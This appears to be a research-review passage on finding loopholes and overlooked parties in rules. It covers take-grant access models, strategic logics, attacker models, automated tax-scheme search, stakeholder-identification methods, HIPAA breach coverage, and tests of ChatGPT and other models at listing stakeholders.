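A shared folder in the secretary's place could not do this, because objects cannot create anything. So it matters here whether the thing in the middle is an intermediary or an instrument.

Snyder states that in a graph made up only of subjects, a subject can acquire a right if another subject already has it and a chain of take or grant arrows connects the two, whichever way the arrows point. *Analysis of access in the Take-Grant model* (2012) calls a group of subjects connected in this way an island if no other subject can be added to it. Every member of an island can get any right that another member has.

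A right can pass from one island to another through objects only along certain patterns of arrows, called bridges. A bridge consists either of take arrows that all point the same way, or of one grant arrow with any take arrows on either side pointing towards it. The folder in the third row has take arrows coming in from both sides and no grant arrow, so the path through it is not a bridge.

These results let a program run the test quickly, without trying sequences of steps, of which the create rule allows infinitely many. The program starts from the visitor, follows take and grant arrows in both directions, and marks every vertex it reaches. If it marks someone who may read the file, the visitor can get the right to read it. When the graph contains objects, the program must also keep track of which part of a bridge it is on, but there are only a few possibilities. In either case, it handles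 each vertex and arrow a limited number of times, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

### How many people have to cooperate

The last row of the table shows what Snyder calls theft, in which somebody acquires a right without any original owner granting it. The secretary takes the right from the doctor and passes it to the visitor through a folder the visitor created. Snyder's definition lets an owner help in other ways, because somebody might trick the owner into granting a different right that makes the theft possible.

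Snyder also found how to calculate the smallest number of subjects who must act. Each subject has an access set, made up of itself and every vertex it can reach by a chain of take arrows, with or without a grant arrow at the end. A second graph joins two subjects if their access sets overlap. An overlap does not count if both subjects can only take from the shared vertex, or if both can only grant to it, because neither could then leave a right there for the other to pick up.

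The program searches this second graph for the shortest path from the visitor, or someone who can grant rights to the visitor, to someone who has the right or can take it from its owner. The number of subjects on that path is the number who must cooperate. Building the second graph takes longer than the basic test because the program has to compare every pair of subjects.

A route that needs fewer dishonest employees may worry a security officer more, but the number doesn't reflect how likely each employee is to help. A route that needs six people who all obey the same manager may be more dangerous than one that needs a single dishonest employee.

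Snyder points out that it is harder to work out afterwards who took part, because conspirators can remove the rights they used. Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, extends the count of conspirators from transfers of rights to flows of information, and uses the result to narrow down who in a network could have taken part in a theft.

### Systems too flexible to search

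The take-grant model was a response to a discouraging result in *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976). That paper represents access rights as a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A designer writes commands that change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects.

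One of their examples is an indirect read. If Sam may read a file and Joe has an "indirect" right over Sam, a command adds the right to read the file to Joe's cell and immediately deletes it. The table is the same before and after, but Joe could briefly read the file. A check that compared only the first and last states of the table would miss this, so a search has to look at every state along the way.

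Harrison and colleagues called a situation safe if no sequence of commands could leak a given right to a subject who lacked it. They proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system. The commands can imitate any computer program, using the table as memory. A designer can make the right leak exactly when the imitated program stops, and Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

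The take-grant model avoids this problem because its four rules are fixed. It also allows unlimited creation, but nobody can add a rule that makes the graph behave like a computer. A finite model of the ward avoids the problem too, because it has a limited number of reachable states to check.

Harrison and colleagues stressed that their result does not rule out proving a particular system safe. They gave a method for systems in which each command makes only one change, but admitted that such systems are not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the original paper, neither of which overturns its main result. One was in the proof of how hard these simple systems are to check, and they corrected that proof.

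Specification writers have a reason to use a restricted language, because the more freely a specification lets new parties and powers be created, the less likely it is that any program can search its rules completely.

### Comparing access with the intended list

A security officer can often search better by starting with the file, finding everyone who could get the right to read it, and comparing them with the people who should have that right. Testing the visitor's access instead requires the officer to suspect the visitor already.

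Suppose the hospital wants only the doctor and a nurse to read the file. In the original graph, where the doctor can grant rights to the secretary and the visitor can take rights from her, the search marks the doctor, the secretary and the visitor. The secretary and the visitor could therefore get access but should not, while the nurse should have access but cannot get it. An officer who read the permissions one at a time would see only that the doctor may read the file.

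Tools that analyse access policies in cloud computing can make this comparison without drawing a graph. They turn the policy into a logical formula and use a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, to search for a request that the policy allows but the owner's list does not. If the solver finds one, the owner can examine it. This method suits large policies, which may cover far more possible requests than anybody could check individually.

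The comparison covers access to the file but not access to the information in it. *Trust Brokerage Systems for the Internet* describes a user who has legitimate access to a database through a safe system and republishes the data through an unsafe one. Similarly, the doctor could read the file aloud to the visitor without changing any arrow in the graph.

### Can a group force the outcome?

The searches so far look for any route to φ, even one that needs everybody's help. Managers may also want to know who could bring φ about against opposition. *Alternating-time temporal logic*, which the survey in the Journal of Applied Logics sets out, can express this. The formula

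⟨⟨C⟩⟩ F φ

means that the group C has a strategy that makes φ true sooner or later, whatever everyone else does. A program called a model checker takes a model and a formula and works out whether the formula is true in the model.

On the ward, the answer depends on whether the delivery robot can choose not to run. A nurse can remove the drug from the tray only in the last column of the table.

| Can this group guarantee φ? | Delivery robot may stay put | Delivery robot always runs | Delivery robot always runs, nurse may empty the tray |
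|---|---|---|---|
| nursing robot | no | yes | no |
| delivery robot | no | no | no |
| both robots | yes | yes | no |
| both robots and the nurse | yes | yes | yes |

If the delivery robot always runs, the nursing robot can guarantee φ by itself, as it could with a conveyor belt. If a nurse can empty the tray, the two robots cannot guarantee φ, but it may still happen when the nurse is busy. The last row is equivalent to the ordinary search for a route, because no one is left who could prevent φ.

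In this logic, the formula requires only that the group members' actions together would be enough, whether or not the members are conspiring. The delivery robot, for example, may have no information about what is on its tray. Managers who worry about accidents need the ordinary search, because an intermediary can help unintentionally.

A model checker can test one such formula in polynomial time, but there may be many groups to test, since twenty agents form more than a million. The checker can skip some of them, because a group that can guarantee φ can still do so when others join it. Designers could also test groups of roles. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre observe in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that norms usually address roles rather than individual agents. A hospital with six roles has only 63 groups of roles to test. Testing by role could, however,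 miss a route that needs one porter to help while another tries to stop him.

The survey also describes a version for norms that agents can break but are sanctioned for breaking. It keeps the forbidden transitions in the model and records the sanctions that each path incurs. A designer can then check whether a group can bring about φ without incurring at least a given set of sanctions. This helps distinguish two faults that look alike from outside: the penalty is too low if the nursing robot hands over the drug and incurs a small sanction, whereas the rule has a loophole if the robot uses the tray and incurs none. Checking formulas of this kind is PSPACE-complete, so the computation required may grow very quickly with problem size.

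### Attackers who plan for the reaction

A principal trying to get round a rule will also think about how the authorities will probably respond. Boella and van der Torre, in *An Attacker Model for Normative Multi-agent Systems*, treat this as a game between an attacker, which is an agent that wants to profit from breaking a norm, and the normative system. The normative system stands for everyone who makes and enforces the norms, such as legislators, judges and police officers.

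The attacker considers each of its possible decisions and predicts how the system would react, given the system's priorities. It then chooses the decision whose consequences it likes best. It usually obeys, because it would rather comply than suffer the sanction.

One exception arises when the system cannot impose a sanction while dealing with something more important. Suppose the members of a file-sharing system must offer each other disk space. An attacker withholds its space while flooding the system with traffic to disable it. Stopping the flood takes priority over punishing the attacker, so the system records the violation but does not impose the sanction. In Boella and van der Torre's formal example of this pattern, the attacker most wants to avoid the sanction, then the required act, and last the effort of creating a distraction. It therefore creates the distraction, which lets it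 avoid both the sanction and the required act.

Other attackers in the paper violate a norm and try to escape the consequences by hiding behind proxy servers, changing their network address or entering parliament to gain immunity. The nursing robot that loads the tray violates no norm, and no attacker in the paper uses a third party to do the forbidden act.

The model could represent such a case, though, because it separates an agent's decisions from their effects. A designer could add an effect rule stating that the patient gets the drug if the tray is loaded and labelled. Given only the managers' rule about handing over the drug, the attacker would predict that the system will not react to the tray. It would then prefer the tray to any distraction, because using the tray takes less effort and carries no risk of punishment.

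### Searching tax law for schemes

Tax law suits automated search because a program can measure how well a scheme works by the money it saves. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) builds on work in this area going back to a 2016 study by Erik Hemberg and colleagues, who used co-evolution to detect tax evasion. In this method, a program has a set of tax schemes and a set of ways to audit them. It repeatedly makes small changes to both, keeping the schemes that escape the audits and the audits that catch schemes. Shelter Check, proposed in 2022 by Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme, aims to use AI to find tax-minimisation strategies proactively.

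Fratrič and colleagues tested their prototype on the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinational companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The principal, a parent company, creates its own intermediaries by setting up subsidiaries in several countries. The subsidiaries license a patent to one another so that profits end up where the tax is lowest.

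The model starts with an American company that owns a patent. The company can create a subsidiary, license the patent or transfer it. Each action has preconditions taken from company law and a label naming the law that allows it. The group can earn $700 million a year in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. Bermuda is available as a tax haven with no sales of its own.

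Whoever licenses the patent to another company can charge 90 per cent of that company's revenue. If a German subsidiary earns $300 million and licenses the patent from a Dutch one, it pays the Dutch company $270 million. If the Dutch company licenses the patent from an Irish one, it passes on 90 per cent of that, or $243 million. About four fifths of the German revenue has then reached the Irish company through ordinary licence fees.

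The prototype collects many plans, not just the most profitable one, and compares those in which the group does business in all four countries. These plans have the same sales, so they would leave the group with about the same profit after tax if the law treated them alike. But when Fratrič and colleagues ranked them by profit, profit fell in sharp steps, which divided the plans into segments. They then counted how often the plans in each segment relied on each law. Two Dutch provisions on dealings with low-tax jurisdictions came up about three times per plan in the most profitable segment, and less than once per plan in each of the others.

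The counts pointed to the Dutch part of the scheme but were too weak to identify the Irish part. To find it, Fratrič and colleagues used a program that learns logical rules from examples. They labelled plans as avoidance if the profit was above a threshold, and the program searched for a structure that these plans shared. The strongest parts of its answer describe the core of the real scheme, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it on to the others.

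The paper reports a precision of 0.833 for the learned rules, meaning that five in six of the plans they flagged were avoidance. It also reports a sensitivity (the share of avoidance plans flagged) of 0.994 and a specificity (the share of other plans not flagged) of 0.670, but these two labels have probably been swapped. The reported F1 score, which combines precision P and sensitivity R as 2PR/(P + R), is 0.743, and that fits a sensitivity of 0.670, not 0.994. If so, the rules missed about a third of the avoidance plans and rarely flagged other plans.

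The test shows that the prototype can recover a famous scheme, which is easier than discovering a new one. Fratrič and colleagues knew which countries, laws and actions the scheme needed and put them all into the model. They also set the learning program to look for a structure that links companies in Ireland, the Netherlands, the United States and Germany.

They consider translating statutes into formal rules the greatest remaining problem. The prototype lets users describe a tax rule in ordinary English, and a language model turns it into code. Even the larger models they tried did not do this well enough, though later models may do better. A translation mistake can add a loophole that the law does not contain, or hide one that it does. Lawyers may also disagree about what a provision means. The prototype can hold several readings of the same law, but this multiplies the work.

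A ban based on the learned rules could also catch companies that are not avoiding tax, so Fratrič and colleagues recommend acting only on the most serious cases and leaving any change in the law to people. They also present the search as a way to make tax planning available to people who cannot afford an adviser, so lawmakers would do well to run it before a law takes effect.

### What an empty search proves

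When a search finds a route, the rule writer can check it one step at a time. If every step is possible in reality, the loophole is real, even if the rest of the model is crude.

A search that finds no route rules out only routes within the model. In the take-grant model, the proof covers every sequence of steps and any number of new folders, but only the people and arrows drawn at the start. If the hospital leaves out a technician who can take rights from the doctor, the program may report, correctly for the model, that the visitor has no route to the file, even though the technician could provide one. The unnamed agent reduces this problem, because the managers do not have to think of the porter by name, but they still have to think of what a porter can do. The tax prototype could not have found a scheme that runs through Luxembourg, because Luxembourg is not among the five countries in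 its model.

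## How can parties missing from a specification be found?

The ward's managers also need a way to find the people and machines they left out of their model. Most methods for this come from requirements engineering, the part of software development that works out what a system has to do. A rule writer who forgets the night porters may leave a route for the sedative, just as a developer who forgets them may build a system they can't use. *Stakeholders in Requirements Engineering* puts identifying stakeholders ahead of every other activity in the field.

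Requirements engineers look mainly for people to consult. A rule writer also has to find people who would rather go unnoticed and machines that could serve as intermediaries but have no needs to express. *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* counts "criminal" as a stakeholder role for a card-access system, because criminals have an interest in how easy the controls are to bypass.

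### Working outwards from a baseline

Sharp, Finkelstein and Galal (1999) complained in *Stakeholder identification in the requirements engineering process* that earlier writers gave examples and categories of stakeholder but no help in finding the stakeholders of a particular system. Their procedure starts from four baseline groups: users, developers, decision-makers and "legislators", meaning anyone who makes rules the system must follow.

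1. List the specific roles in each baseline group.
2. For each role, find its suppliers, who give it information or do supporting work.
3. Find its clients, who use or inspect what it produces.
4. Find its satellites, who deal with it in some other way.
5. Repeat the steps for the roles found in steps 2 to 4.

On the ward, the nurses are users of the nursing robot. Their suppliers include the pharmacist who stocks the sedative cupboard, and their clients include the patients. The delivery robot may not appear until the next round, when the managers ask how the pharmacist gets medicines to the ward.

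The procedure has no natural end, because the pharmacist has suppliers, who have suppliers of their own. If the managers start with 4 roles and each role leads to 5 new ones, three more rounds bring the total to 4 + 20 + 100 + 500 = 624. A rule writer can shorten the list by keeping only parties that could help a sedative reach a patient or that would suffer if one did. But somebody has to judge each role, and they could easily dismiss a cleaner who moves trays.

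Ready-made lists of stakeholders save some of the work. According to IEEE, the engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 specifies 13 classes of stakeholder, including trainers, maintainers, "disposers" and regulatory bodies. Few people would think of disposers unprompted, but they can matter a great deal. In 2010, patient records leaked because somebody disposed of photocopiers without erasing their hard drives. *A Taxonomy of Stakeholders* offers a more detailed checklist. It draws broad circles around the product, lists typical classes of stakeholder within each circle, and divides each class into roles that vary from project to project.

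A checklist can still leave someone out. For example, none of the standard's 13 classes obviously fits a visitor who drinks from a cup containing another person's sedative.

### Asking people to name other people

Snowballing relies on what people in the organisation know. In Soo Ling Lim's version, StakeNet, an analyst asks each known stakeholder to name others and rate their influence, then asks the people they name the same questions. The answers form a network with an arrow from each person to everyone they named, and the analyst ranks the stakeholders by their positions in it.

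Lim tested the method on RALIC, a completed project at University College London to replace the cards that people use to enter buildings and borrow library books. The system had about 30,000 users. For comparison, Lim compiled a reference list of 85 stakeholders from interviews and from project documents dating from the start of the project until after the system was in use. The snowball began with 22 names. After four rounds and 61 responses, it had produced 127 names and 70 roles.

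Recall is the share of a reference list that a method finds. Lim reported high recall for both people and roles, but recall for roles can't have been perfect. *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics*, which reanalyses the data, mentions that the snowball found nobody in some of the roles on the reference list, and that it found other roles the list lacked. Even if the snowball found all 85 people on the reference list, at least 42 of its names were not on it.

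Some of those 42 may have had little to do with the project, but others may have been stakeholders missing from the official record. The study did find a critical role that the project team had missed, and missing it had serious consequences for the project.

The network measures are meant to reproduce the order of importance in the reference list. Betweenness counts how often somebody lies on the shortest path between two others. PageRank ranks people highly if highly ranked people recommend them. For the snowball, the correlation between the roles' order in the network and their order in the reference list ranged from 0.46 to 0.68, where 1 would mean identical orders. The analysis first removed any role that was in only one of the lists, so these figures don't account for missing roles.

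A ranking also helps a rule writer less than it helps a developer. Developers have limited time for interviews and want to talk to the most influential people. A porter with no influence over the ward's plans may still be able to carry a sedative to a patient, so the managers should read the bottom of the list as carefully as the top.

Snowballing reaches only people whom somebody already on the list knows or thinks of. If a contractor collects trays at 3 a.m. and the day staff have never met her, repeated rounds among the day staff will not find her. The managers can reduce this problem by starting from several separate places, such as the pharmacy, the night shift and the cleaning company. *A Taxonomy of Stakeholders* describes a department head who claims to know everything that happens in the department, and advises going to the shop floor anyway.

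*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) recommends a similar process for recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or videos. An analyst interviews the platform's operators, consumers and content providers to find parties further upstream and downstream. The analyst then adds stakeholders from published work on similar systems. These can include parties that nobody in the organisation knows about, such as a kind of contractor that caused trouble in another hospital.

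These methods are harder to apply where anybody can join. In open-source software, strangers can copy a program, change it and build products on it without telling its authors. According to *How Firms Adapt and Interact in Open Source Ecosystems* (2022), most ways of identifying stakeholders were designed for traditional software development and lack empirical validation in this setting. IVI, an Irish research institute, says that finding every stakeholder in a software ecosystem is often impossible because there are so many and the interfaces are open.

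### Who is affected but not involved?

Snowballing tends to find people who take part in a project. In the early 1980s, Werner Ulrich, a Swiss planning theorist, developed twelve questions to bring in those who bear the consequences without taking part. The questions are in four groups of three, and the first in each group is about people. An analyst answers every question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. The answers below are examples of what the managers might write.

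| Subject | Question about people | How things are | How they ought to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Whose interests does the rule serve? | the patient with the prescription | every patient on the ward |
| Power | Who can change the conditions that the rule depends on? | the ward's managers | the managers and whoever schedules the delivery robot |
| Knowledge | Whose expertise counts? | the nursing robot's engineers | the engineers, the night nurses and the porters |
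| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? | nobody | a patients' representative |

The managers are looking for the differences between the last two columns. The patient in the next bed appears in the first row, and the delivery robot appears in the second, through its scheduler.

Ulrich did not expect the questions to produce a complete list. He held that every plan has to leave somebody out, and that planners should state where they drew the boundary so that others can challenge it. Challenging it does not require technical expertise; for example, the patient in the next bed can object to the ward rule without knowing anything about robots.

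Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, also distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who never use it but are affected by it. For an electronic record system, the doctors and nurses who enter notes are direct stakeholders, and a patient who never uses the system is an indirect one. Designers ask how the system could benefit or harm the members of each group, then look for conflicts between values, such as privacy and speed.

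Both approaches are better at finding affected parties than at finding intermediaries. The delivery robot has no interests, so a search for people who could gain or lose from the rule will miss it unless somebody asks how the harm would reach those people.

Naming a group does not give it influence either. *Who's at stake?* argues that the word "stakeholder", as used in British technology policy, can be tokenistic for the people whom institutions affect most. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) recommends carefully choosing a person to represent each group. A rule can protect patients who were not consulted, but a patient who has watched the ward for a week may know routes around it that the managers have never noticed.

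### Checking each rule for empty and narrow slots

The managers can also look for missing parties in the text of their rules. In 1995, the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a "grammar of institutions" that divides a rule into five parts. The ward rule divides as follows.

| Part | Meaning | In the ward rule | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | whom the rule addresses | the nursing robot | Who else could do this? |
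| Deontic | must, must not or may | must not | |
| Aim | the act or outcome | hand the sedative to the patient | What else has the same result? Who else could receive it? |
| Conditions | when, where and how | empty | Does the rule really apply at all times and places? |
| Or else | the penalty | empty | What happens if somebody breaks it? |

Later researchers added a part for the object, which helps here because it makes the managers consider the patient and the sedative separately.

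Crawford and Ostrom gave some of the parts a default meaning. If a rule does not name its addressees, it applies to every member of the group, and if it states no conditions, it applies everywhere and always. An empty slot can therefore make a rule broader than its author realised, or hide a disagreement about who must act. "The sedative cupboard must be locked at night" names nobody, so the nurses may think that the pharmacist locks it while the pharmacist relies on the nurses.

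A narrow slot is harder to spot because the sentence looks complete. One way to test it is as follows:

1. Name the next wider class for whatever fills the slot. For "the nursing robot", this might be "robots on the ward".
2. List the members of the wider class that the rule leaves out, here the delivery robot and perhaps a cleaning robot.
3. Put each one into the rule in turn and ask whether the managers would want to forbid that too.
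4. If the answer is yes, widen the class again and repeat the test.

Widening the term again, to "anyone or anything that can carry a cup", adds porters and visitors. Widening "the patient" in the same way adds the neighbour. The managers should also change several slots at once, to catch cases such as a delivery robot at the wrong bed. If each of three slots has three alternatives besides its original wording, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, of which 63 are new.

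The result depends on how the managers classify things. If they think of the delivery robot as a kind of trolley, it will not be on their list of robots. The test also needs a rule to start from, so it cannot reveal a danger unrelated to any existing rule.

### Comparing HIPAA with recorded breaches

Another way to find what a specification misses is to start from past failures. *How Good is a Security Policy against Real Breaches?* (Kafalı, Jones and colleagues, 2017) does this for HIPAA, the American law that binds certain holders of health records, using a government report of 1,577 security and privacy breaches.

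For each breach they examined, the researchers wrote down the violated norm, then wrote the most relevant HIPAA clause in the same form and compared the two. A norm in their system has a type (commitment, authorisation or prohibition) and four slots: the subject, who must comply; the object, to whom the subject answers; the antecedent, which is the condition; and the consequent, which is what the norm requires, allows or forbids.

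To compare the contents of two slots, a program places them in a tree of 104 concepts and counts the links, d, between them. Their similarity is

1/(1 + d) × (similarity of their other properties)

Two identical concepts score 1, and the score falls as they get further apart. The score for a pair of norms is normally the average of its four slot scores. But when the HIPAA clause logically covers the condition and the conduct in the breach, those two slots each score 1.

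The photocopier breach shows the advantage of a broad description. HIPAA requires procedures for disposing of "electronic media" that hold patient data, which covers photocopiers' hard drives even if nobody thought of photocopiers when writing the rule. In another case, an employee emailed a questionnaire to patients in a way that let them see each other's names. The closest clause only *permits* disclosure to the individual concerned, whereas the breach was a failure to do something, so the breach and clause scored 0.001 as a pair, the lowest possible value.

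Kafalı and colleagues calculated these scores for a sample of 40 breaches, chosen to match the mix in the full report. Two undergraduates wrote the norms separately and then resolved their disagreements.

| Kind of breach | Number in the report | Number in the sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 642 | 15 | 87% |
| Improper disposal | 58 | 3 | 83% |
| Hacking | 191 | 7 | 78% |
| Loss | 129 | 5 | 40% |
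| Unauthorised access or disclosure | 338 | 10 | 32% |
| Unclassified | 219 | 0 | |

The average similarity score over all 40 was 65 per cent, which the paper calls HIPAA's "coverage". This is not the share of breaches that HIPAA covers, because a law could score 65 per cent by matching every breach moderately well.

The low scores for loss and unauthorised disclosure suggest that HIPAA deals less well with accidents than with attacks. Of the 1,530 breaches with enough detail to classify, the researchers counted 669 as accidental and the rest as malicious. Improper disposal was an exception to the pattern, as it was accidental but scored 83 per cent. Each category had only three to fifteen cases, so a few different choices could have changed the scores considerably.

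The score is less useful for finding missing parties, because the distance between two concepts is the same in both directions. In one worked example, "physician" and "healthcare worker" have a similarity of only 0.17. A rule that binds all healthcare workers covers every physician, so a low score in the subject slot may mean that the rule is already broad enough. A rule that binds only physicians would get the same score when a nurse caused the breach, but that rule would have a real gap.

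Across the sample, average similarity was 0.78 for subjects, a perfect 1 for objects and only 0.57 for conduct. These scores are weak evidence that HIPAA has the right parties and just needs clearer instructions, because the object slot holds the organisation that the subject answers to, and there is no separate slot for the patient whose record leaked. The breach report also comes from organisations that HIPAA already binds, which must report breaches to the department, so even a large breach at an app outside the law can be absent from it.

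Breaches among business associates fell significantly after the rules began to bind them directly, according to a study by Niam Yaraghi and Ram Gopal that Brookings describes. To find other parties the law omits, an analyst would need reports of incidents it doesn't cover, such as complaints to consumer agencies or news stories. On the ward, the managers could take every case in which a patient was unexpectedly drowsy, list everyone and everything that handled the drug, and check whether any rule mentions them.

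### Estimating how many names two lists have missed

None of these methods shows how many parties the managers still have to find. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They solve it by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second.

Suppose a nurse lists 12 stakeholders and a pharmacist, working alone, lists 10. They have 8 names in common, so together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14. The pharmacist's list includes 8 of the nurse's 12 names, or two thirds. If the pharmacist also found two thirds of all the stakeholders, then 10 names are two thirds of the total, and the total is 15. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ names with m in common, the estimate is

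N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

One stakeholder is therefore probably still missing. The estimate is sensitive to the number of shared names.

| Names in common | Names found | Estimated total | Estimated number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 13 | 13.3 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |

Someone has to decide whether different names refer to the same party. If the nurse writes "porters" and the pharmacist writes "transport staff", treating them as different removes one match and raises the estimate. Chance also affects the estimate. A standard correction for small numbers gives 13 × 11 / 9 − 1, or about 14.9, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the true total could easily be 16 or 17 even if the method's assumptions hold.

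The main assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that a stakeholder on the nurse's list is no more or less likely to be on the pharmacist's. This fails if the nurse and pharmacist talk, read the same organisation chart or had the same training. It can also fail when they work separately, because some stakeholders are easier to think of than others.

Suppose there are 20 stakeholders. Ten are obvious, and each list-maker has a 90 per cent chance of naming each of them. The other ten are obscure, and the chance of naming each is 10 per cent. Each list will have about 10 names, 9 of them obvious. On average, the lists share 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 obvious names and 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 obscure ones. The estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12. The two list-makers have found about 12 names between them, so they would conclude that they had nearly everybody, even though 8 stakeholders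 were still missing.

The estimate can also be too high. If the nurse lists people on the ward and a lawyer lists regulators and insurers, their lists may share only one name, and lists of 12 and 10 would then suggest a total of 120. But colleagues are probably more likely to miss the same parties, which makes the estimate too low.

The estimate is therefore most useful when it is high, as a warning to keep looking. The managers can make it more reliable by choosing list-makers who work in different ways. One might start from the organisation chart while another follows a tray around the building for a day. With a third list, a statistician can also check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than independence would predict.

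### What ChatGPT found for a mission to Ceres

Language models can produce a list of stakeholders in seconds. *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks* (Ofsa and Topcu, 2025) tested this with a NASA student design challenge. The challenge was to plan a mission to take a crew of four to Ceres, a dwarf planet in the asteroid belt, and land at least two of them by the end of 2049.

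They gave the mission statement to ChatGPT-3.5 in 25 separate conversations and asked it to list the stakeholders. Their prompt explained that a stakeholder could be a person, an organisation, an engineered system or a feature of the environment. They compared each answer with a reference list of 12 stakeholders they had drawn up themselves.

| Stakeholders per answer | Average | Standard deviation |
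|---|---|---|
| On the reference list | 6.76 | 1.56 |
| On the reference list but missed | 5.24 | 1.56 |
| Too specific | 4.80 | 2.72 |
| Wrong | 0.20 | 0.41 |

The average recall was therefore 6.76 out of 12, or 56 per cent. Outright errors were rare. In one, ChatGPT assigned the crew's flight to Ceres to a NASA programme that deals only with flights to the International Space Station. Most of the surplus answers were too specific for this stage of planning. For example, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory is one of several organisations that might run the mission.

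A rule writer could be more forgiving about those answers. Engineers who settle on a particular laboratory too early may lock themselves into one design, but someone looking for routes through intermediaries wants particular names. The rule writer would still have to spend time sorting through nearly five extra names in every answer.

The omissions are more serious. ChatGPT named NASA's administration and the mission's operations staff every time. It often overlooked communication networks, launch operations and existing equipment the mission might use, and it never named the spacecraft's operating environment, although the prompt had mentioned environments. Ofsa and Topcu suggest that its training texts may reflect engineers' habit of considering only people and organisations. An environment is not a stakeholder in the sense used for the ward, and without it the recall would be 6.76 out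 of 11, or 61 per cent. But somebody might bring about a forbidden outcome through launch equipment or communication networks, much as they might through the delivery robot.

Asking the model several times can reveal stakeholders that it names only some of the time. The crew appeared in about half of the answers, so five independent conversations would all miss them only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). Repeated asking will not find a stakeholder that the model never names, and neither will the two-list estimate, because every list would omit it.

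### Newer models and simulated stakeholders

ChatGPT-3.5 was already old when this study appeared in March 2025, with training data that ended in September 2021. Ofsa and Topcu chose it because it was free, although subscribers could use GPT-4. Its score is a poor guide to what 2026 models can do. No comparable test of a 2026 model seems to have been published, although several newer studies cover related tasks.

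The closest is Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, which automates snowballing. It starts with a set of roles, such as developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. For each role, a language model plays the stakeholder and names others who influence the system or feel its effects. If Sₜ is the list after t rounds and ΔSᵢ is the set of roles that stakeholder i proposes, then

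Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ ΔS₁ ∪ ΔS₂ ∪ …

The program merges two roles if their descriptions are similar enough. It stops when a round adds nobody new or when it reaches a set number of rounds. The simulated stakeholders then suggest risks, and the program ranks the risks by the network positions of the stakeholders who suggested them.

The risks this process produced for a companion chatbot scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty, on a five-point scale, than those a single model brainstormed. Zhou and colleagues also divided 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries into 11 teams. Teams that began with risks from the program then identified more risks than teams that began with a list from 45 AI practitioners.

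These tests measure the quality and number of the risks, but not how many stakeholders the snowball missed, because they do not compare its roles with an independent list. The snowball may have blind spots because one model can play a hundred roles without learning anything about the ward, whereas each new interview in Lim's project could add something that no previous interviewee knew. The program might also merge a nursing robot with a delivery robot because their descriptions are similar, although the loophole depends on the difference between them.

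Two other studies test how well models work with stakeholders who are already present. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of 12 interviews at a cybersecurity company. At the best of four settings, the model extracted every requirement on the reference list, and 73 per cent of the 22 requirements it produced matched the list. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 130 requirements from 26 people. In 43 per cent of cases, the new version included something that the person thought important but had not mentioned.

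Models can evidently help people say what they want, but even a perfect summary of the interviews will leave out a porter whom nobody interviewed or mentioned.

### What a reference list can prove

The figures for StakeNet and ChatGPT depend on reference lists that people compiled, and those people could have missed stakeholders too. Suppose a project has 20 stakeholders and the reference list contains 12 of them. A method that finds exactly those 12 has a measured recall of 100 per cent, although its true recall is 60 per cent. If another method finds the same 12 and 4 of the remaining 8, its measured recall is no higher, and the 4 extra stakeholders count as mistakes.

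A low score against a reference list shows that a method overlooks real stakeholders, as long as the list is reasonable. ChatGPT, for example, missed the launch operations in many of its answers, which is a failure whatever else might belong on the list. A perfect score shows only that the method agrees with whoever wrote the list.

The quality of the lists also varies. Lim's list drew on documents from the whole life of the project, including the period after people started using the cards, so it could include stakeholders who became visible only when something went wrong. But Lim collected the data after the project had ended, and *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* warns of hindsight bias. People who already know who turned out to matter will probably name more of them than they could have at the start. Ofsa and Topcu's mission has never flown, so their list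 doesn't draw on operational experience.

Incident records have a similar limit. Kafalı and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out new kinds of breach, however many old ones they classify. People who are harmed but don't know the cause, or don't know where to complain, will not appear in the records.

The managers could test a method on parties they already know about. They might remove every mention of the delivery robot from the ward's documents, give the documents to an analyst or a language model, and see whether the answer includes anything that could carry a tray. If they repeat this with ten known parties and the method finds seven, its recall is about 70 per cent for parties of that kind. Somebody had already noticed all ten, though, so the method will probably do worse with more obscure parties.

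A complete list is possible where something physically limits who can act. If the sedative cupboard opens only to registered badges, and the lock works, the badge register lists everyone who can open the cupboard, but not the people a badge-holder might then give the drug to.

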